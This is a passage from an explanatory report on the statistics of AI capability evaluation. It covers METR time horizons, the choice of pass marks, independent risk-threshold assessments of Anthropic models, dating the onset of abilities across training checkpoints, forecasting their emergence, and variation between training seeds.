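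The horizon is also sensitive wherever a model's success rate changes little with task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon across most of that range. Moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, though both are roughly tenfold increases on METR's graph.

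The growth rate of the time horizons is more stable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with several treatments of the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in each. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

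### Human, practical and conventional marks

METR measures the difficulty of tasks by human performance, but its 50% pass mark is a convention and does not correspond to the success rate of human experts, who also fail some tasks. METR's times come only from successful attempts, so a task that most experts fail can look short if one of them finishes it quickly. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

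A pass mark based on human experts also depends on which experts are chosen. METR's professionals had little background knowledge of each task, so METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so a model that matches a contractor could still be slower or less reliable than the person it would replace.

Testers can measure a 50% pass mark with relatively few tasks. A mark of 99% is closer to what many users want, but the rule of three from the previous section means testers would need about 300 tasks with no failures to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time.

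A pass mark based on use is set at the level where the model's work is good enough for a particular purpose. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met what Epoch calls its employee standard, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. A pass would help Epoch a good deal in deciding whether to hand over the work, but another organisation would have to repeat the test with its own tasks and requirements.

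EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without human help. In October 2026, the estimated rate was 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. With a pass mark of 50%, the agents would count as able to monitor training runs but not to write serving code.

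These rates imply a far shorter horizon than a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% pass mark, horizon estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam concludes that the benchmark greatly overstates what models can do in practice.

The comparison is rougher than those ratios suggest, because Naam converts scores on Epoch's index into estimated METR horizons. A high pass mark is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. If these made up a quarter of real requests at every length, no model could exceed 75%, and every model's 80% horizon would be zero, however capable the model was. METR avoids much of this problem by choosing self-contained tasks with clear instructions, which makes its results easier to interpret but leaves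 out the unclear requests that are part of most jobs. The two horizons should therefore differ, and some of the difference reflects the tasks as well as the models.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

A developer's safety framework may set a threshold, such as the ability to automate AI research, that no single test score corresponds to. To conclude that a model is below the threshold, the developer needs tasks that the model fails but a model above the threshold would complete. Such tasks become hard to find as models improve.

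In June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend from earlier models and partly on a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. It had also watched the model make poor choices about, for example, which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

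For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from the developer: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests of its own.

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. The November system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a statement by METR (2026) that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR drafted the statement, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final version.

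Expert judgement can take account of weaknesses that no benchmark measures, but readers cannot recalculate the verdict with a different pass mark, as they can with Ruth's scores or METR's horizons. The word "reliably" also matters, because a model that fails often could still speed up research considerably if engineers can check its work and try again. Such a model may fall short of full automation while having much of the effect that the threshold is meant to catch.

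METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that effect directly, with much more access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

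Naam says Anthropic expects to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, but the interval extends well below and well above it. AI may also account for only part of the total. The estimate therefore cannot establish whether Anthropic has crossed such a threshold. A company that had to decide would need a rule for uncertain cases, such as treating the threshold as crossed unless the evidence excludes it.

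Naam calls the secrecy of the evidence irresponsible for a company in this position. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This is more useful than publishing nothing, but outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by its own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

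### Setting the mark before or after the results

A researcher who sets the pass mark after seeing the three checkpoints' scores can reach almost any conclusion about when the ability emerged. A pass mark of 25% puts its onset at the early checkpoint, 30% at the middle one and 35% at the late one, while at 50% none of the checkpoints has the ability.

A researcher who chooses the mark after seeing the scores can give different verdicts to two equally good models. Suppose both have a true accuracy of 35% and each answers its own random set of 100 questions. Their scores will differ about 94% of the time, and the researcher can then put the mark between them and announce that only one model has the ability. With a mark fixed at 50% beforehand, the models would receive different verdicts less than 1% of the time. A fixed mark close to 35% would still separate them about half the time, so the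 test needs enough questions even when the mark is chosen in advance.

Setting the pass mark in advance also makes forecasts checkable. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, and in March Cotra said the forecast already looked much too low. Nobody could have scored the forecast if it hadn't specified 50%, because an 80% horizon might have been ten times shorter.

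Researchers sometimes have good reasons to revise a procedure after seeing results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated some recent models' 50% horizons. METR published the old and new results together, which lets readers see how much the change mattered.

A goal set in advance may still leave the pass mark open. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, which would fail a 50% mark but easily pass a rule requiring one success in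 ten attempts. The 35% also excludes tasks completed with help, which an intern may ask for.

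## Finding the checkpoint at which a capability appears

Researchers often say that an ability appears at the first checkpoint whose mean score is significantly above guessing, as Ruth does. On her 100-question test, that is the late checkpoint.

But an onset is a change, and none of Ruth's three significance tests compares one checkpoint with another.

### Comparing one checkpoint with another

Suppose first that the middle and late checkpoints had answered different questions. Their standard errors are 4.6 and 4.9 points, and the standard error of the difference is

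$$\text{SE}_{B-A} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2} \approx 6.7$$

The 7-point gap gives a $z$ of about 1.0 and a two-sided p-value of 0.30. Even the early and late checkpoints, which are 12 points apart, give a $z$ of only 1.8 and a p-value of 0.07. So although only the late checkpoint is significantly better than guessing, it is not significantly better than either of the others.

Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, describes the same mistake in brain research. Researchers who record electrical activity from the scalp often test every time point separately and report the first significant one as the start of the brain's response. Rousselet calls this an interaction fallacy, because it assumes that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result is itself significant. An onset is a lasting absence of an effect followed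 by its lasting presence, and separate tests don't assess that pattern. The procedure also treats each earlier non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which would be rash for the middle checkpoint because Ruth's test had low power.

The checkpoints in fact answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. If $d_i$ is the late checkpoint's score on question $i$ minus the middle one's, and $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, then Miller gives the paired standard error as

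$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i - \bar{d})^2} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two checkpoints' scores across questions. If both tend to get the same questions right, $r$ is positive and the standard error shrinks. With $r = 0.5$, it falls from 6.7 points to 4.7, and $z$ rises to about 1.5.

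That is still not significant. By the exact McNemar test, the late checkpoint's net gain of seven questions is significant only if it missed at most one question that the middle checkpoint answered correctly. A gain of eight and a loss of one gives a p-value of 0.039, while a gain of nine and a loss of two gives 0.065.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that models with similar accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions, and that comparing them question by question can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Many individual answers change from one checkpoint to the next, although one might expect checkpoints from the same run to agree more closely than separate models do.

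### False alarms in a long series

If a model guesses throughout training, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of producing at least one significant score. If the ability is dated from the first significant score, a single false alarm before the real onset makes the date too early, however clear the later scores are. With ten guessing checkpoints before the onset, the chance of this is 40%.

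Tests of successive checkpoints are rarely independent. The weights may change little between two checkpoints, so the model gives many of the same answers, including some that are right by chance. Suppose the 20 checkpoints fall into five groups of four, with identical answers within each group. The chance of at least one false alarm drops to 23%, but each false alarm now lasts for four checkpoints and looks much more convincing.

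Using the same questions for every checkpoint makes this worse when the model has a fixed habit. If a model always chooses option A, and A is correct for 33 of the 100 questions, every checkpoint with that habit passes Ruth's test. Using the same questions doesn't link the checkpoints' results if the model picks at random each time.

The standard Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the significance level by the number of tests, $m$. Holm's method, also standard, compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are correlated, and Holm's method never finds fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

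The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. With $m$ tests, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and declares the $k$ smallest significant. This suits a search through many possible effects. Yang and colleagues used it to check whether teaching models to assess their own abilities had changed what they could do. Each comparison covered one question before and after training. Of the 4,848 comparisons, 32 remained significant, all in coding. They caution that the other results do not prove that nothing changed.

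It is a poor choice for dating an onset. Clear effects late in training relax the threshold for the early checkpoints, where a false alarm matters most. Suppose a model guesses at five checkpoints and then has an unmistakable ability at the next fifteen. With independent tests, the methods compare as follows:

| Correction | Threshold facing the five guessing checkpoints | Chance of dating the ability too early |
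|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 23% |
| Bonferroni | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Holm | 0.01 for the smallest p-value | 5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.04 or higher | at least 18% |

In Rousselet's simulations of brain recordings, the Benjamini–Hochberg method put the onset too early 32% of the time. The five other methods each did so at most 6% of the time.

The stricter corrections make real abilities harder to detect. With three checkpoints, the late one's score of 38 passes under all three methods. With 20 saved checkpoints, Bonferroni raises the lowest passing score from 33 to 39, so the late checkpoint would fail even if its answers stayed the same.

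### Test length and checkpoint spacing

The power calculations also show how far a longer test moves the first significant checkpoint. Suppose a model's accuracy starts to rise from 25% at step 20,000 and gains one point every 1,000 steps. Given the minimum detectable effects, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the ability at these steps:

| Questions | Step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 31,500 |
| 1,000 | 23,600 |
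| 10,000 | 21,100 |

As the test gets longer, the estimated step approaches 20,000, where accuracy first rose above chance. Rousselet found that estimates of when a response begins also depend on sample size. With 50 trials per condition, all six methods typically placed a response that began at 160 milliseconds between 22 and 44 milliseconds too late. The most popular method was 34 milliseconds late with 50 trials and 18 milliseconds late with 150.

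Defining onset by a fixed accuracy avoids this problem. The step at which true accuracy crosses 30% depends on the training run and the kind of question, and a longer test estimates that step more precisely without changing it. The 30% threshold still has to be justified, as any pass mark does.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits precision, because a change can happen anywhere between two of them. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a measure of a network's internal structure collapses early in training and then recovers, and wider spacing can shift the estimated low point by a few hundred steps.

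The measured onset of a capability can be imprecise even when checkpoints are closely spaced. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved 1,000 steps apart. At each checkpoint, a simple classifier was used to detect moral distinctions from the model's internal activations, with 60% accuracy as the threshold for onset. For distinctions that depend on combining several words, the onset was step 5,000 on average over four seeds, but it ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 across individual seeds. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so this spread comes from the measurement. The reported onset for grammar, step 6,000, falls within that range, so it is uncertain whether grammar or these moral distinctions appeared first.

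### Thirty prompts per checkpoint

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses far fewer measurements to claim that three parts of a skill appear in sequence during training. The skill is labeling sentences from examples in the prompt, with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". The model first copies a label that occurs more than once, then learns to withhold a label when none has repeated, and finally learns to choose the label that goes with the right kind of sentence. The evidence comes from six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, with 30 prompts of each type per checkpoint.

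Thirty prompts are enough to show a large change. When no label had repeated, the 1B model still gave a label on 63%, 73% and 60% of prompts at the first three checkpoints, and on 13%, 3% and 17% at the last three. The drop from 60% to 13% (18 prompts to 4) is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of prompts, but it could have occurred anywhere between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens. The differences within each group of three are small enough to be chance.

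The evidence for the last stage is weaker. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model chose the right label on 20 of 30 prompts (67%). If guessing scores 50%, the one-sided p-value is 0.049 before correcting for the five checkpoints tested. The Wilson interval is 49% to 81%. The average preference for the right label was positive at this checkpoint and at the final one, which gives some further support.

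Neither model shows the whole sequence. The 1B model could copy at its first checkpoint and learned to withhold later, but it never learned to choose by kind of sentence. The 7B model could already copy and mostly withhold at its first checkpoint, so we can't tell which it learned first. The three-stage order therefore combines part of each model's history. Gao and Gao also argue that the order follows from how the parts depend on one another, and much of the support for the order comes from that argument.

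### Fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints

Scores would move up and down during training even if the test were perfectly precise. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and computer code. In eight of nine task categories, the largest model's scores improved in the long run but fluctuated throughout training. Many individual answers alternated between right and wrong long after the early stages, and larger models were not consistently steadier.

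Over the last fifth of training, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points between checkpoints. If a model's accuracy fluctuated as much around a constant 31%, most checkpoints would fall between 25% and 37%. Ruth could then find a significant checkpoint after a non-significant one without any lasting progress, even if she tested each with unlimited questions.

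The amount of noise between checkpoints varies with the test. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. They recommend measuring a benchmark's noise from the final checkpoints of a run, which requires no extra training.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, trace the instability to two sources. Parameter instability comes from training itself, because any one checkpoint may catch the weights in an unrepresentative state. Evaluation instability comes from the test, for example when the model samples a lucky answer. Their remedy treats each source separately:

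- To steady the parameters, they average the weights of the last $N$ checkpoints and test the merged model. If the random disturbances in the checkpoints are independent, averaging divides their variance by $N$.
- To steady the test, they sample several answers to each written question and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. They don't do this for multiple-choice questions, where extra attempts mostly reward guessing.

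They measured stability by Kendall's $\tau$, which for $n$ checkpoints is

$$\tau = \frac{4P}{n(n-1)} - 1$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in which the later checkpoint scores higher. A value of 1 means that scores always rise, and 0 means they show no trend. On four mathematics and coding tests, the combined method raised the average $\tau$ from 0.65 to 0.81 for a model with 8 billion parameters. Merging four checkpoints raised it from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU.

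A smooth curve is easier to read, but $\tau$ is higher when scores rise steadily, whether or not the model really improved steadily. It also doesn't measure the size of each change. The scores of 26%, 31% and 38% have a $\tau$ of 1, although no two of them differ significantly by the unpaired test.

Merging checkpoints can also shift the measured onset of a capability. Nishida and colleagues show that, when checkpoints are close together, a merged model scores roughly the average of its members. If the score rises steadily, the average of $N$ evenly spaced checkpoints lags the latest one by $(N-1)/2$ intervals. With four checkpoints saved 12.5 billion tokens apart, the lag would be about 19 billion tokens. Merging also often raises scores, which makes the onset earlier. Requiring only one success in $k$ attempts moves it earlier still, because that is a lower pass mark.

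### Abilities that come and go

Averaging makes sense if the fluctuations are noise around a stable trend. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports changes that such noise does not explain. One of its tests gives the model 32 solved arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, then an unsolved problem whose correct answer breaks the sequence. The model can either solve the problem or continue the sequence.

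OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The test has 494 questions, so the standard error at 81% is under 2 points. Wen and colleagues call these reversals mode-hopping and saw them in several other tests where following a shallow pattern leads to a wrong answer.

They checked three other explanations:

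- The model might simply be erratic on every test. But scores on ten common datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, stayed stable.
- All-or-nothing marking might exaggerate small changes. But the swings remained when they scored the difference in probability between right and wrong answers.
- The weights might be bouncing around a good solution at every training step. But one further step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, and merging five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

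Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow mechanisms compete with general ones for limited capacity in the network, and that the data in each stretch of training helps to determine which prevails. When they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either calculation or pattern-matching, its behaviour settled into whichever one the data favoured. They describe this as a preliminary experiment on a single test.

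Some of the swings deserve less weight than the arithmetic result. In another test, the model has to infer a historical figure's identity from a set of biographical facts and then answer further questions about that person. For one figure, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. But that test has only five questions, each sampled 200 times, so a change on a single question can move the score by 20 points.

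The model's score under that prompt collapsed at 2.19 trillion tokens, but whether it lost an ability depends on the definition of ability. On the conditional analysis, it may have been able to subtract all along and stopped trying to because the prompt gave it another pattern to follow. Either way, there is no single checkpoint at which doing the sum under that prompt appeared, so a researcher could report how often the model succeeds across a range of checkpoints.

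### Better ways to date an onset

The simplest improvement is to require the gain to still be there at a later checkpoint. If a guessing model takes 20 independent tests, the chance of two significant scores in a row is about 4%, compared with 64% for at least one. Requiring a second significant score helps much less when neighbouring checkpoints give nearly identical answers, so the confirming checkpoint should be far enough away for the answers to have had time to change.

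A stricter version works backwards. The researcher tests the last checkpoint at the 5% level, then the one before it, and stops at the first failure. The onset is the earliest checkpoint that passed. This estimate is too early only if the last checkpoint at which the model was still guessing passes, which has at most a 5% chance, regardless of the number of checkpoints or the correlation between them. But one unlucky score stops the search and makes the onset look too late. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 38%, each checkpoint passes 87% of the time, and ten independent ones would all pass only 25% of the time. The method therefore needs a long test and an ability that persists once it appears.

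Change-point methods use the whole series at once. One of them, CUSUM, adds up how far the scores lie above or below their overall mean. Suppose eight checkpoints score 25, 33, 24, 26, 37, 35, 38 and 38, with a mean of 32:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 25 | 33 | 24 | 26 | 37 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
| Running total of differences from the mean | −7 | −6 | −14 | −20 | −15 | −12 | −6 | 0 |

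The running total is lowest after the fourth checkpoint, so the estimated change lies between the fourth and fifth. Ruth's rule would have given the second checkpoint, because a score of 33 out of 100 is barely significant.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applies CUSUM and similar methods to a model's ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 1,000 sentence pairs per category. It interprets a detected change point as a qualitative transition in the model. That interpretation needs further evidence, because CUSUM returns a checkpoint for any rise in scores. If the scores rose in a straight line, it would return the middle of the series.

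Fitting a curve shows whether the change was abrupt as well as when it happened. For a four-option test, one possibility is

$$A(t) = 0.25 + \frac{u - 0.25}{1 + e^{-(t - t_0)/w}}$$

where $t$ is the training step, $u$ is the final accuracy, $t_0$ is the midpoint of the rise and $w$ measures how long the rise takes. If $w$ is large, the model improved gradually and a single date says little. With only three checkpoints, a curve with three unknowns can pass through every score, leaving nothing with which to check the fit.

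The estimated date $t_0$ also needs a confidence interval. A researcher can draw 100 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting values of $t_0$. Each question drawn must keep its answers from all the checkpoints to preserve the correlation between checkpoints. The interval accounts for the random choice of questions but not for fluctuations in the weights, which show up as scatter around the curve.

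Rousselet found that a change-point method had an average error of 25 milliseconds, compared with 34 to 49 milliseconds for the five methods based on significance tests. The change-point method's estimates were still usually too late, and the set-up assumed that a response existed.

Detecting a change during training is harder. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard alarms, using signals that do not require labelled answers, on training runs in which the quality of a network's internal representations was known to decline. Even the best combinations, chosen with hindsight, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through the training data), and they also went off in some runs without a decline.

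The researcher should confirm the onset on questions that were not used to choose it, whatever the method. The first significant score is often partly luck, and a score on new questions does not benefit from that luck. Testing only the chosen checkpoint cannot show whether performance peaked there briefly, so the researcher should also test the neighbouring checkpoints on the new questions.

### Forecasting an onset in advance

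In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tries to predict when a model will acquire induction, which here means the ability to continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Howe counts the ability as present when the model's advantage on repeated sequences reaches 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and an advantage of 2 nats means the right continuation is about 7.4 times as probable.

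Induction depends on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token. These heads form first, and the forecast relies on detecting them. Howe issues the forecast when a score for this behaviour in the first layer reaches 0.10.

Howe trained 30 small, two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed. The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 is a perfect match. The median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to onset. A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. Howe had planned to compare the two methods by rank correlation alone, and reports that this measure failed to distinguish forecasting the event from detecting it as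 it happened.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not acquire the ability. Ten had no repeated sequences in their training data, and five had only one layer, too few for induction heads. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

The first forecasting rule put the onset between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe set this 300-step interval using the errors on 15 of the runs, aiming to cover 90% of onsets, and checked it on the other 15. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new kinds of run:

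| Test | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds, same set-up | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The interval is an improvement on a forecast that ignores the seed. A single forecast for every run would have had to span 1,750 steps to cover all 30 original onsets.

Howe next looked for counterexamples to the rule and found two. In a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself, the alarm went off in all ten models that were unable to learn induction. A combined alarm, which also required early signs of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in those ten. It also correctly ordered ten other runs by onset, with a median warning of 1,900 steps before onset.

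The second failure concerned the fixed delay. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to onset, with a median of 0.843. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one:

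$$1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}} \leq t_{\text{onset}} \leq 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe also fixed this rule before testing it at a new learning rate, where its intervals contained all five onsets. It is much less precise than the first rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread of onsets in the original 30 runs. But it still works when a change in the training settings shifts the time scale.

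The error rates are estimated from few runs. The three tests with rules fixed in advance covered 24 of 25 onsets, which is consistent with the 90% target but also with a true coverage rate as low as 82%. Howe counts no false alarms in 33 models that could not acquire the ability, provided the alarm suits the language. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

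An earlier part of the study shows why Howe insists on fixing rules beforehand. In 466 runs of networks that generalise long after memorising their training data, one signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning of that ability. It failed a preplanned confirmation test because it had largely detected the experimenters' changes to training instead.

Howe also examined published checkpoints from Pythia and two generations of OLMo. The early signal came before induction in all seven sets of checkpoints, but the checkpoints were too far apart to give precise timing. For OLMo-2, the ability was absent at 1 billion tokens and present at the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. The smallest Pythia model later lost much of its induction behaviour, so a forecast of when an ability will appear does not imply that it will last.

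Howe acknowledges several limits. The study covers one ability in small models, mostly trained on artificial languages, and Howe recorded the advance predictions in the project's own public repository rather than with a third party. Most abilities that worry developers have no known early signal of this kind. Developers of frontier models also usually have only one training run, with no comparable runs in which the ability was blocked, so they cannot directly measure how often the alarm would be wrong.

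## Whether one model's result holds for others

Ingrid can accept that the late checkpoint does better than guessing and still object that all three checkpoints come from one training run. More questions, repeated answers and better intervals make the estimate for that run more precise, but they don't show how a second training run of the same model would have turned out.

### The unit of analysis

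The unit of analysis is the level at which a researcher draws a conclusion. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes it from the unit of observation. If a researcher runs a model 20 times and averages the results, there are 20 observations, but the unit of analysis is the model. Treating the answers as if each came from a separate participant is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of analysing 1,000 answers from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

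Suppose the late checkpoint scores 38% on a test of 10,000 questions. The standard error is about 0.5 points, so this is a precise statement about that checkpoint. As evidence about models trained in the same way, it is a sample of one. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for the information lost in such cases, Kish's design effect:

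$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the average number of answers per run, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between runs. If the true accuracies of different runs vary around 38% with a standard deviation of 10 points, $\rho$ is about 0.042 and the design effect is about 425. The 10,000 answers then estimate the average accuracy of such runs only about as precisely as 24 answers from 24 different runs would. Asking one run 100 questions would be equivalent to 19 such answers, and asking each of three runs 100 questions would be equivalent to 58, more than any number of questions put to one run. Ingrid cannot estimate $\rho$ from a single run, because that takes at least two.

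### What each claim requires

Researchers use the same score to support claims of very different breadth, and each kind of claim requires them to repeat something different:

| Claim about | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | Questions, sampled answers and prompts |
| A training recipe (architecture, data and settings) | Whole training runs with new seeds |
| A model family | Several runs at each of several sizes |
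| Language models at large | All of this in families with different designs, data and developers |

A researcher who reports results from several seeds may have repeated the training or only the test, because a seed can fix the random choices made during training or the random choice of words when a finished model answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the second kind of seed. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The reported gains of several new training methods over a common starting model were no larger than that model's own variation between tests. Testing a trained model with 20 seeds improves the estimate of its score, but still covers only one training run.

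Testing new training runs on the same questions doesn't rule out a lucky choice of questions, because an unusually easy set would raise every run's score. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a test of reasoning in two language varieties from Cameroon, has 114 examples. Its report counts how many of three training seeds beat chance, and describes the count as a measure of consistency across runs instead of independent replication.

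*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each training run as the unit of analysis and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. If a run doesn't reach a given level within its budget, the analysis uses that budget as a lower bound on the training needed. The same approach suits estimates of when an ability first appears. If a run still lacks the ability at its last checkpoint, the ability would appear later or never, so averaging only the successful runs would give an estimate that is too early.

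### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much difference the seed makes when training small transformers. At each model size, they trained 200 models on addition, their main task, and 250 on counting, with the same data and settings but different seeds. The addition problems had their digits written in reverse order, with hints marking the digits' positions. Models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the counting task, models trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60.

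At many sizes, some models handled the longer problems well and others mostly failed, with few in between. Zhao and colleagues then plotted score against size in the usual way, with one run per size and the same seed throughout each graph. On the counting task, the score jumped suddenly with seed 93 and rose in a nearly straight line with seed 205.

They chose these two seeds because one had the highest value for suddenness (the emergence score described earlier) and the other had the highest for steadiness, so the contrast is the largest in the data. The curves also depend less on the seeds than the labels imply because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same seed number gives unrelated starting parameters to models of different sizes. Each curve is in effect a series of separate draws, one per size. It jumps when the draws for neighbouring sizes come from different clusters, and climbs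 steadily when they come from the same cluster and that cluster is slowly improving.

The most common addition score rose abruptly at a certain model size, but the share of models that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. The only exception was the step from two layers to three.

### How often one run per size shows a jump

Suppose that 40% of runs learn a skill at one size and 60% at the next, and that a researcher trains one model at each size. The possible results are:

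| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |

If the probability that a training run produces a skill is 40% at a smaller model size and 60% at a larger one, researchers who each train one model per size will often disagree. More than a third would find the skill only in the larger model, and about one in six would find it only in the smaller one. To detect the 20-point rise with 80% power, a researcher would need about 97 runs at each size.

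With more sizes, a clean jump becomes more likely. If the success rates at five sizes are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, a single run at each size has a 57% chance of showing only failures up to some point and only successes after it. Researchers who each ran this experiment and saw a clean jump would disagree about where it is. The first success would come at the third or fourth size in 40% of all such experiments, and at the second or fifth in 17%.

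This account of emergence differs from the one based on scoring rules. Each jump is real, because one model has the skill and the other doesn't, but the model size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

### Clusters under continuous scoring

An all-or-nothing mark could create two clusters by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also scored the addition models by their loss on the worst token in each answer:

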